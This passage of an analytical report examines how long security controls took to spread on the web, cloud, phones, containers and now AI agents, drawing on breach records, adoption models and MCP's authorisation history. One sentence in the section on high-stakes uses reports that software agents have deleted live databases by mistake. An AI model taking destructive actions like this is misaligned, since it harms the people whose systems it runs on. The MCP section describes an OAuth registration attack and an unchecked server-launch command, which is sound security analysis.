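| Flawed or malicious images | 2013 | About 2018 | 2017–2018 | 2015 (−3) | 2015 (−3) | None by 2026 (over 8) | Unknown; 49% of surveyed organisations used signing in 2025 |
| Escape from a container to its host | 2013 | About 2018 | Unclear; runC flaw disclosed in 2019 | 2016 (−2) | 2015 (−3) | 2016 for Docker's kernel filter (−2); none in Kubernetes by 2026 (over 8) | Unknown |
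| Intruders in Kubernetes clusters | 2015 | About 2019 | By 2018 | 2017 (−2) | 2017 (−2) | 2017 for role-based access in the standard installer (−2) | Unknown |

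## What do breach records show about the delay?

The milestones show when controls arrived and how widely people used them, but not whether anyone became safer. If the controls worked, web application breaches should have fallen as defences against injection matured, and cloud storage breaches should have fallen once Amazon began blocking public access to storage buckets by default. Breach records can't confirm either decline, because the definitions in the best long series keep changing and the catalogues of cloud breaches are small and selective.

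The long series of breach records comes from the telecoms company Verizon. The *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* drew on more than 500 cases that Verizon's own investigators handled between 2004 and 2007. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. Verizon now counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data, so an open storage bucket that nobody is known to have read doesn't qualify.

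### Web applications from 2008 to 2026

The table gives the share of breaches that Verizon linked to web applications. The 2016 figures come from the law firm Cooley's summary, *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016), and the original 2025 figure comes from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025).

| Report | Sample | What Verizon counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
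| 2008 | Over 500 cases | Web application used as a way in | 34% |
| 2016 | 2,260 breaches | "Web app attacks" | 40% |
| 2025 | 12,195 breaches | "Basic web application attacks" | 12%, later given as 18% |
| 2026 | 22,624 breaches | "Basic web application attacks" | 10% |

Much of the apparent three-quarters fall in web attacks since 2016 is probably relabelling. Verizon began sorting incidents into nine patterns in 2014 (Verizon, 2015), so the first two rows count different things. By 2026 there were seven. One of them, System Intrusion, covers the more complex attacks, including most ransomware, in which criminals typically encrypt a company's files and demand payment. A ransomware attack that starts through a web application may well be counted there. System Intrusion made up about 60% of breaches in 2026, and web applications were an increasingly common way in.

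The share also depends on what else is in the sample. Verizon recorded 2,281 basic web application breaches in 2026, up from roughly 1,460 a year earlier (12% of 12,195). The number rose by more than half, but the share fell because other breaches rose faster. Verizon had also started collecting ransomware cases in bulk, and it says its contributors may have become better at noticing simple web attacks.

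Even the 2025 figure is uncertain. The 2025 report gives it as 12%, but the 2026 report gives it as 18%, which would mean the number of web breaches hardly changed, from about 2,200 to 2,281. The 18% may be a mistake, because the revised shares add up to 107%, while the five on the cover of the 2025 report add up to 100%. Either way, the six-point difference is much larger than Verizon's stated margin of error of 0.9 points, which covers only random variation in the sample.

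The category doesn't track injection either. In the 2009 report, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and two other kinds of web attack contributed to nearly half of the hacking cases, according to DShield's *2009 Data Breach Investigation Report*. In 2026 the most common action in the web pattern was logging in with a stolen password, which prepared statements and escaping don't prevent. This change is the best hint in the series that injection has become less important, but only a hint, because the early samples were small and came from a different mix of victims. The main dataset for Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2010) had 141 cases. eWeek's *Verizon Data Breach Study Finds Little Change in Attack Patterns* (2015) gives 1,367 breaches for the 2014 report and 2,122 for the next.

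### Cloud breaches and the controls that already existed

Verizon sorts the assets in its breach records mainly into servers, people, user devices, networks and media. A rented server counts the same as one in a company's own building, so these categories can't show whether the cloud became safer.

The closest substitute is Verizon's category for employee mistakes, which includes databases put online without access controls but also emails sent to the wrong person. Its share of breaches fell from 25% in 2024 to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, about when Amazon's and Microsoft's new defaults were spreading. However, Verizon attributed the 2025 fall to a change in who contributed data, "not a miraculous lack of people making mistakes". In 2026, the number of these breaches rose from 1,449 to 1,750, even as their share fell.

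Volunteers have compiled catalogues that cover only the cloud. One, ramimac's *AWS Customer Security Incidents*, lists publicly disclosed incidents with known causes at Amazon's cloud customers. It begins with a 2014 breach at Uber and covered more than twenty incidents by May 2022, when ramimac discussed it in a talk, *OWASP DevSlop* (ramimac, 2022).

*Why You're Getting PWNED on AWS*, an informal blog post, attributes 80% of the cases on the list to three recurring problems. Leaked long-lived access keys were the most common way in, though their share alone must be lower than 80%. Amazon offered expiring credentials before any of these cases occurred, so a control already existed for all the leaked keys.

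The catalogue leaves out exposed storage buckets and databases on the grounds that they are already well understood, so it misses a large part of the problem. Datadog Security Labs counted close to 20 publicly reported breaches through public S3 buckets in 2022 alone, about as many as the catalogue had gathered in eight years. The setting that blocks public buckets had been available for more than three years by then. Datadog also found at least three breaches through Elasticsearch, a search database that didn't require a password by default.

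So most catalogued cloud breaches probably involved a leaked credential or a wrong setting for which a control existed, but nobody has a reliable percentage. A catalogue's purpose also affects which cases it includes. PrimeHarbor's *Breaches.cloud*, a second catalogue, aims to help security staff explain the risks of specific mistakes to their managers, which favours cases with a clear mistake.

The cause of a breach can also be disputed. After a breach at the Indian brokerage Upstox, a researcher blamed a compromised access key, while the chief executive blamed a third party's data warehouse. *Cloud security breaches and vulnerabilities 2021 in review* notes that both may be right.

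"A control existed" can also mean either that a general security principle applied or that a dedicated control was available. The dataset *cloud incidents* labels each case with codes for the controls that applied. The codes for Accenture's open buckets in 2017 are for enforcing access rules, limiting privileges and guarding the network boundary, all general principles that long predate the cloud. Amazon's dedicated control, the block on public access, arrived more than a year after the exposure. By the strict definition used for the milestones, Accenture's case therefore falls inside the lag. The bucket breaches of 2022 came after the control was introduced but before it was the default everywhere.

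### Why phones hardly appear

In 2015 Verizon used data from its own mobile network to check its impression that phones played almost no part in breaches. The first pass found hundreds of thousands of infections on Android phones, but most were adware, according to iTnews' *Mobile security threat 'overstated'*. Only 0.03% of smartphones a week had more serious malware.

This is a rare case where the number of devices was known. A weekly rate of 0.03% means 3,000 infected phones for every ten million. The annual rate would also be 0.03% if the same phones stayed infected all year, but nearly 1.6% if different phones were infected every week. Verizon called the number negligible, which is fair in the first case but less so in the second.

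A year later, Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* still had no significant real-world data on phones as a way into organisations. In 2026, user devices of any kind, including laptops and desktops, were involved in just 5% of breaches where the asset was known.

Phones now appear in breach records mainly as a way to trick people. In staged tests described in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), people fell for calls and text messages 40% more often than for emails. The phone figure comes from 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the success of mobile social engineering as "up 40%", but the comparison is with email, not with the year before.

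The record of phone breaches may be thin because phones were better designed or because they held nothing worth stealing. Marc Spitler, who co-wrote the 2015 report, favoured the second explanation. He told Dark Reading that criminals make money from hijacked computers by sending spam or flooding websites with traffic, and weren't going to do that with phones.

Prompt patching can't be the reason, since the Cambridge study found most Android phones insecure in those years. The sandbox and store screening might explain it. A sandboxed app can still show advertisements, so we would expect so much adware if the sandbox was working, but also if criminals saw no better use for a phone.

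Thieves have more to steal now that people bank on their phones. Verizon's review of 2025 mentions malware that intercepted calls to steal banking details and a program that took over elderly people's Android phones. But Verizon excludes attacks on individuals unless an organisation also suffers a loss, so its figures would omit most victims of this kind. The small number of phone breaches is therefore weak evidence that phones are well designed, especially for recent years.

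Attacks on containers are even harder to find in breach records. Verizon's main asset types don't list containers separately, so a break-in like the one at Tesla would probably count as an attack on a server.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling risk

Part of the rise in known breaches after 2003 came from new disclosure laws. That year, California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when their data had been stolen, and other states followed. Before these laws, most companies could keep quiet about a breach. Verizon noted in 2008 that the laws also influence whether a company calls in investigators, and so whether its case enters Verizon's sample.

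Reporting rules are still changing. Since May 2025, Australian companies with a turnover of at least A$3 million have had to report ransom payments within 72 hours. Ransomware gangs also publish lists of victims, but Verizon warns that the gangs recycle old breaches and invent new ones to impress other criminals.

A bigger problem is that breach reports rarely include the number of systems in use. Suppose one million servers are running without a certain control, and attackers breach one in every 1,000 a year. Five years later there are four million servers, and half have the control, which stops the attack completely. The unprotected half is still breached at the old rate, so the number of breaches has doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a year even though the rate across all servers has halved.

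| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in use | 1 million | 4 million |
| Servers without the control | 1 million | 2 million |
| Breaches in the year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average risk per server | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Suppose breaches double from 1,000 in year 1 to 2,000 in year 6, while a security control halves the risk per server. Without the control, there would be 4,000 breaches in year 6. The control is about to reach majority coverage, so the lag is about to end just as the number of breaches looks worst. If companies reported a quarter of breaches in year 1 and half in year 6, the public record would show a fourfold increase, from 250 to 1,000, although breaches had only doubled.

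Overlapping categories also make the records harder to interpret. The Capital One breach began with a flaw in a web application, so it counts as both a web breach and a cloud breach. Adding up platform totals would count such breaches twice, while assigning each to one platform would hide the other's role. In the 2008 report, the percentages for entry routes add up to 130% because one breach could involve several routes.

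Attackers also change methods when a control blocks them. Verizon's 2008 report argued that a criminal who wants money has little reason to spend effort on a well-defended target while an easier one is available. A control can therefore look more effective than it is, because some of the breaches it prevented at one target happened at another instead.

In the 2026 report, for example, the use of hackers' usual remote-control tools in System Intrusion breaches fell by 27% as defenders got better at detecting those tools. But the use of legitimate remote-support software, which companies often allow on their networks, more than tripled. Anyone counting only the hackers' usual tools would think the problem was shrinking.

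### What the records can date

Attackers often exploit flaws long after a fix is available. In the 2008 report, 71% of the breaches that exploited a known flaw came more than a year after the fix, and none came within a month of it. The problems described above don't undermine this finding, because it compares dates within a single set of attacks and doesn't require a count of systems.

Attackers still exploit old flaws. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and nearly half of those with recent activity came under attack almost every day. Four fifths of the flaws attacked this often had been catalogued before 2024. Fixes can't prevent every attack, because attackers used 29% of the flaws on the list before they were publicly known, according to a 2025 analysis that Verizon cites. But where a fix existed, the damage continued for as long as many systems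 lacked it, so the date of the first control is a poor guide to when harm ends.

Breach records can also give the latest possible date for the start of serious harm. If an investigator documented a breach in 2014, harm had begun by then, but it may have begun much earlier, particularly before 2003 or where the victim never noticed. This is why several harm dates in the milestone tables are written as "by" a certain year.

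Breach records can't show when a lag ended. A fall in breaches could come from a new list of contributors, a new category or a more profitable target elsewhere, and a rise could come from growth alone. Only direct measurements of coverage, such as Helme's crawls or Datadog's counts of protected servers, can show when the lag ended.

Testing whether coverage then reduces harm requires a different comparison, between the breach rates of similar systems with and without the control in the same year. Changes in the law or in the number of systems would distort this comparison much less. But careful companies tend to adopt controls first, as Stock and colleagues' study of website headers suggested, and they would probably suffer fewer breaches even without them.

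## Why did the delay arise, and what ended it?

Missing technology explains only part of the delay, because system owners often had a usable security control and didn't apply it, sometimes for reasons that made sense to them. Web encryption existed for 21 years before it covered half of desktop page loads, and Amazon's hardened metadata service took about six years to cover half of Amazon's servers.

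### Attackers need time to learn a system

A new system can seem safe just because nobody has studied it yet. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows and Firefox. It compared the time from a release to its first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the next. The first interval was longer in 431 releases (62%), even though ordinary bugs turn up fastest right after a release, because users hit the obvious ones first. The median release went 110 days before its first flaw, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. The paper calls this grace period the honeymoon effect.

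"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" attributes the honeymoon, the time between a software release and the discovery of its first flaw, to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. Of these first flaws, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed in older code and can't have been easy to find. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, presumably because attackers already knew that code.

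The effect is fairly modest. If flaws turned up at a steady random rate, the first interval would still be longer in half of all releases. The 110 days is also short compared with lags of many years. Learning a new kind of system may take much longer than learning a new release, though the study didn't measure this. For instance, browser-side scripting flaws went undescribed for at least eight years.

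AI is now making flaws much easier to find. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. Much of that fall came from the growth in disclosed flaws, since the number exploited stayed the same. Still, the extra disclosures didn't lead to extra attacks. Attackers with a similar model could presumably learn a new system just as quickly, which would shorten the honeymoon.

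### Who pays when security fails?

In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause at least as many security failures as bad design. They compare American and British banks. American banks had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff became careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously.

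Newer platforms have the same problem. When a thief steals a login cookie, the visitor suffers, but only the site owner could have added the HttpOnly flag. Android phone makers gained little from fixing phones they had already sold. Computer owners also leave each other exposed. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's point that someone might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

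Customers can reward safer products only if they can recognise them. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale and the price falls to about $1,000. Software makers have the same problem, because careful testing costs money and customers can't see whether it was done.

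Anderson and Moore also argue that a company building a new platform tends to neglect security at first, because strict rules make work harder for the outside developers it needs to attract. Google's app store fits this pattern, since it published apps unchecked until 2012. But Apple and Amazon were new to their markets when Apple opened its store with app review and sandboxing in place and Amazon launched its storage service with private buckets.

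### Why early adopters gain so little

Some controls protect people only if others use them too. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model this by letting each user's benefit grow with *x*, the share of users who have adopted the protocol:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = eᴹ − 1

Here *M* is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. A user adopts when the benefit exceeds the cost, *c*. Setting the two equal gives the tipping point, the share beyond which adoption continues on its own:

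x* = (eᶜ − 1) / (eᴹ − 1)

Suppose universal adoption is worth 3 units to each user. If adopting costs 2 units, the tipping point is 33%, so adopting isn't worthwhile until a third of users have done it. If it costs 1 unit, the tipping point is 9%. Halving the cost therefore cuts the number of users who must adopt before it is worthwhile by almost three quarters.

Protocols that prove who sent a message are also hard to enforce while some honest senders don't sign their messages, because an unsigned message may be genuine or forged. A recipient who accepts unsigned messages gets little protection, and one who rejects them loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted the protocol. Browser makers faced the same problem with unencrypted pages, which is why the strict HTTPS default came so late.

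SSH, an encrypted way to control a server remotely, avoided this problem. A company could move its staff and servers to SSH and get nearly the full benefit immediately, even if no other company did the same. The new commands also worked much like the ones they replaced.

A cloud customer who blocks public access to a storage bucket is protected whatever other customers do, so network effects can't explain why those controls spread slowly.

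### Old systems stay in use

On Amazon's cloud, older servers were much less likely to enforce the hardened metadata service, and millions of phones ran versions of Android with known flaws for years. Protections also reached phone browsers slowly. In *Time Does Not Heal All Wounds*, Luo, Laperdrix and colleagues tested 351 versions of 20 popular Android browsers, released between 2011 and 2018. After the first popular site requested a protection, it often took several years for half of the browsers to support it. Six of the 20 browsers had received no update since 2016. Many also relied on a component of Android to display pages, so two people with the same version of the same browser could have different protection.

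Website owners also keep old software running. In June 2026, Helme found 9,264 sites that reported running a version of PHP (a common web programming language) that stopped receiving security fixes in 2022.

Buying a new product may not remove old flaws, because developers carry code over from one version to the next. Clark and colleagues traced 61% of the flaws in Windows Vista to earlier versions of Windows.

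### IPv6, DNSSEC and route security

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes three internet upgrades that stalled after the technology was ready. It attributes the delays to practical obstacles, such as installation costs and the need to keep older systems working, and economic ones, such as the lack of any reward for going first.

IPv6, standardised in 1998, gives the internet far more addresses than the older IPv4. Because it is mainly a remedy for address shortages, its adoption is better evidence of how long a basic protocol takes to replace than of how security develops. The two versions aren't compatible, so early adopters had to keep supporting IPv4 to reach everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* (2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first reached half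 on 28 March 2026. It also gives a worldwide figure of 43% from APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) cautions that adoption has followed very different paths in individual economies.

DNSSEC protects the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The owner of a name signs its entries, and software on the user's side checks the signatures to detect forged entries. Twenty years after the 2005 standard, checking had reached 36% and signing only 7%, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The protection works only when both happen, and SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* cites a 2023 estimate that both happened about 1% of the time.

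Owners have signed 62% of names with DNSSEC under .nl, the Dutch domain run by SIDN, compared with about 5% under .com. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) attributes the high Dutch rate to incentives, including financial ones. But the Internet Society's *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* points out that registries' payments and free software haven't made DNSSEC worthwhile in general, and suggests that its design may be partly at fault. APNIC's article says the tools have improved enormously, while a 2026 opinion piece on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, argues that DNSSEC is still harder to switch on and keep working than it should be. HTTPS may also have reduced demand, since a browser sent to a fake site will usually detect a missing or wrong certificate.

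Route security has done much better. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a network can announce someone else's addresses by mistake or on purpose. RPKI, a system standardised in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed authorisation naming the network that may announce them. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict it.

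These authorisations covered half of IPv4 routes by 1 May 2024, 12 years after the standard (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024). Coverage reached almost 60% in late 2025 (*A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, 2025) and 67% in June 2026 (Ipregistry, *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 2026). Big companies moved early, as they did with HTTPS, so coverage in 2024 was higher by traffic than by number of routes. About 70% of the traffic that Madory and Snijders measured that year was heading for protected routes.

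Route security probably spread faster because a few very large carriers connect most of the internet. Once they reject invalid announcements, those announcements reach a half to two thirds fewer networks, so publishing an authorisation is useful even if most small networks check nothing. By April 2024, all but one of the largest carriers were rejecting them. An attack that January showed how widespread enforcement already was. Someone logged in to Orange España's account with a leaked password and changed its authorisations so that the company's own routes looked invalid. One of those routes soon reached fewer than 20% of the points where researchers monitor routing.

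The authorisations confirm only which network a route starts from. A newer control, ASPA, helps check the rest of the path. In early 2026, published ASPA records covered about 0.5% of networks, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

### Free tools, defaults and mandates

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread: free certificates from Let's Encrypt, browser warnings about unencrypted pages and the order to encrypt US federal websites. The timing supports the explanation based on free certificates, at least for smaller sites. Helme counted 62,043 sites that redirected visitors to HTTPS in August 2015, a month before the first Let's Encrypt certificate, and more than eight times as many by March 2020. Most of the browser warnings came too late to explain the first half of the rise.

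The same comparison of dates is possible for some controls on other platforms:

| Control | Available to users | On by default | Half covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on public storage buckets | 2018 | 2023 | By 2023 |
| Hardened metadata service | 2019 | In stages from 2022 | About 2025 |
| Phone sandbox | 2008 | 2008 | By 2009 |
| Monthly Android fixes | 2015 | Partly from 2019 | About 2018, for one update a year |
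| User namespaces for containers | 2016 | Not in Kubernetes | Unknown |

Making a security control free isn't enough to end the delay. Amazon's customers could use the hardened metadata service at no extra charge, but only 7% of servers enforced it after three years. Public container images also still contain known flaws, even though free scanners can find them. Let's Encrypt removed most of the work of getting a certificate as well as the price, whereas someone still has to fix the flaws a scanner finds.

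Defaults have worked better. Enforcement of the hardened metadata service tripled in the year after Amazon began building it into system images, although the sample also changed. The effect is clearer in Helme's data on a header that tells browsers where to report errors. About 12,000 sites sent the header in 2020 and 289,021 in 2026. Of the 2026 sites, 97% direct the reports to Cloudflare, which handles traffic for 44% of the sites in the crawl and turns the header on by default. The header doesn't stop attacks, but its spread shows how much one company can increase adoption without site owners doing anything.

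Sometimes, though, the default follows the rise in coverage. Chrome's strict HTTPS setting did, and Amazon's 2023 default for all new buckets probably did too. The block covered 73% of buckets by about the autumn of that year. If only half had it before the change in April, then 46% of all buckets would have to have been created in roughly six months:

0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 50% = 73%

That seems unlikely. Most buckets probably already had the block, in some cases because Amazon's website applied it to new buckets before it became the general default. On phones, sandbox coverage didn't have to rise, because the sandbox came with the app stores. Phone makers held up Android fixes, and Google made progress by relying on them less. Nobody has measured coverage for containers well enough to test any of the three forces.

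Mandates have the weakest evidence. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names. The rule worked on merchants but didn't reach other sites. No mandate seems to have bound most owners of cloud servers, phones or containers before coverage rose. Rules may still affect what companies buy. Venture in Security's *Cybersecurity technology adoption cycle and its implications for startups and security teams* argues that most security teams adopt a new tool only when compliance standards or customers demand it, or when a large supplier starts offering it. This is the opinion of two people in the industry, not a survey, but it fits the slow spread of controls that each owner must choose to adopt.

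### When waiting makes sense

Anderson and Moore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational for many software companies, because customers reward new features and being first. Site owners who put off HTTPS until 2015 also saved several years of certificate fees. But in both cases, much of the risk fell on users, who had no say in the decision.

A better argument for waiting is that controls designed before anyone knows the threats may protect the wrong thing. Bucknall and colleagues describe OSI, a set of network protocols that international standards bodies tried to specify in full before anyone had built them. Compromises between competing interests made OSI so complicated that it was hard to make different companies' products work together. It lost to the internet's TCP/IP, whose designers had to show working versions as they went. By the early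 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. But OSI covered much more than security, and one of its security components survived as the format for HTTPS certificates.

Some security controls have also become outdated. Browsers once had a filter for cross-site scripting that sites could control with a header. According to Helme, the filter could itself introduce vulnerabilities. Browser makers have since removed it, but 163,114 sites still send the header. Within eight months, the makers of MCP, the main standard for connecting AI agents to tools, had moved away from their first method of registering programs because developers kept implementing it badly.

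Uncertainty about threats can't excuse decades of delay, though. The internet's early designers belonged to a small community of researchers who trusted each other, and some of them thought strong barriers were both futile and unwelcome. That view became much harder to defend in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The DNSSEC standard came 17 years after the worm, and the route security standard came 24 years after it.

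Phones are the best evidence against waiting for attacks before building defences. Apple and Google had sandboxes in place in 2008, three years before the first serious malware on Android, and both systems still rely on them. The designers already knew from desktop computers what unconfined programs could do. A sandbox also limits every app, whatever attack it carries, whereas the scripting filter had to recognise malicious code.

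Android's all-or-nothing permission screen, another of Google's early designs, worked less well, and Google had to replace it in 2015. Google had much less experience to draw on for this design because it depended on how people would respond to the screen.

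## How fast are AI agents spreading, and which controls exist so far?

Agents have probably spread faster than the web, cloud, mobile or containers did, and the first controls for them also came quickly. But few of those controls are on by default, and nearly all the figures on how widely companies use them come from surveys rather than measurements.

The first widely used assistants that could call outside tools appeared in 2023. That March, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services, such as travel sites. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Coding agents such as Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, followed in 2025.

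### What can an agent reach?

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a program around the model gives it a list of tools. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs it and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. In MCP, small programs called servers provide the tools. A local server runs on the user's computer, while the agent connects to a remote one over the internet.

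An agent's reach therefore depends on its tools and on the accounts they can use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open someone's Google Drive only through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with an access key. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and sorted them by what they do:

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
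|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds make up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads. They are hard to restrict because an agent with a browser can act on any site where the user is logged in.

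These shares are approximate. A language model sorted the tools, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time on the kind of tool and 72% of the time on whether it was general-purpose. Download figures also measure installations rather than use, and Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to them.

A local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions", according to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), so it can reach a great deal from the start. That makes it more like an old desktop program than a sandboxed phone app.

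### Adoption compared with earlier platforms

Bucknall and colleagues compare MCP's growth with the early internet's. They cite Stein's count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers in February 2026, 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

The counts of MCP servers and hosts aren't very comparable. Stein began with 73,338 candidate servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, projects that nobody had marked as a favourite, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't describe their tools. Most of these are published code projects, so one may have no users while another runs on thousands of machines. A host was a computer that somebody had bought and connected, often for many people to share. MCP servers have also become very easy to make, and the share of new ones built with help from an AI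 coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

The closest equivalent to a host is a remote MCP server that answers when another computer contacts it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 of these, not counting local servers or those on private networks. One directory, MCP.so, listed over 16,800 servers in 2025, according to *ADR* (2026).

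Using a smaller count barely changes the comparison, because the internet passed both 7,973 and 19,388 hosts in about 1987, roughly 18 years after it began. The comparison calls for caution mainly because the early internet was a closed research network that had to be built. MCP servers run on computers and connections that already exist, so we expect them to spread more like an app than like a network.

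None of these counts measures how many companies use agents. The most direct evidence is a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). In it, 70% said their organisations now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Among organisations like these, then, agents reached mainstream adoption no later than 2026. If they reached it in 2026, it took about three years from launch, compared with five for containers, six for smartphones and nine for both the web and the cloud.

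The date could easily be too early for companies in general, because firms with security decision-makers on staff are probably larger and more technical than most. In a European survey commissioned by AWS, a little over half of companies used AI of any kind, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. The share using agents must be lower and may well be under half.

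Many companies that run agents limit how much they can do without human intervention. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. It found that 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. An organisation can therefore count as an adopter while its agents do very little unsupervised.

### Do high-stakes uses spread more slowly?

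Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Even with better models, organizations still have to test a system where it will be used, change how people work and satisfy regulators. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

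If they are right, security would have more time to catch up where failures do the most harm. Stein's figures partly support this. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, and most action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. Tools for financial transactions are a growing exception. In the practitioner survey, 44% of the 69 people who answered a question about uses named finance and banking, nearly as many as named technology.

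However, Stein rates a tool by the occupation it supports, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. A tool that edits files gets a medium rating whether the file is a holiday photo or the code that runs a payment system. Software agents have already deleted live databases by mistake, and in Zorz's survey roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live business system without anyone checking. A hospital may take years to let AI diagnose patients and still give a coding agent access to their records database. The slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems plausible to me for medical or legal decisions, but it gives less protection against agents that maintain the software those decisions rely on.

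### How MCP got its authorisation

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version didn't require remote servers to check who was using them. Later versions added authorisation in stages:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authorisation |
| March 2025 | Optional authorisation through a standard called OAuth |
| June 2025 | Servers must reject access tokens meant for other servers |
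| November 2025 | A new way for programs to identify themselves, with the old one kept as a fallback |

OAuth lets a program use someone's account without having the password. If an agent needs a user's calendar, it sends the user to the calendar service's login page. Once the user approves, the service sends a one-time code to a return address that the agent gave earlier. The agent exchanges this code for a token that gives it access to the calendar.

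Developers normally register a program with each service in advance, including its return address. That is impractical when any agent may need to connect to any server, so the March 2025 version recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself at first contact. An attacker can also register a program this way, with their own return address, and send the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim approves and the server's checks are weak, the code goes to the attacker, who can then use the account.

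Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025, while Bucknall and colleagues call it optional. Both descriptions fit, because authorisation itself was optional, but a server that offered it over the web was supposed to use OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues recorded the login process on 119 servers and probed it for nine kinds of flaw. They found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 115 servers (96.6%). Many of the 325 flaws could leak private data or let an attacker take over an account.

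The 96.6% applies only to the 119 MCP servers tested, which the researchers chose because they used dynamic registration. They started with 1,118 such servers and had to drop most, including 316 with strict company access controls. Those 316 may have been better protected than the rest, so the true share of flawed servers could be lower. But the test covered only servers that had tried to use OAuth. Of all 7,973 live servers, 30% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in.

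Many of the open servers probably do no harm. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, mistakenly put online without a login, where anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records. It resembles the open storage buckets of the cloud's first decade.

The November 2025 version of MCP replaced dynamic registration as the preferred method. A program now identifies itself with a web address where its maker publishes its details, including its return addresses, and the server can check a request against that page. But the maintainers kept dynamic registration as a fallback so existing programs would still work. Amazon had made the same choice with its old metadata service, and six years later about half its servers still accepted the old requests.

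In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official development kits take the command that starts a local server from a settings file and pass it to the operating system unchecked. Anyone who can alter the file can therefore run any program on the computer. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a flaw in MCP, which assumes settings files are trustworthy, and that the makers of agent software should add safeguards. One proposed fix would have let agents start only verified servers, but no existing local server could have launched until its developer published the file needed to verify it.

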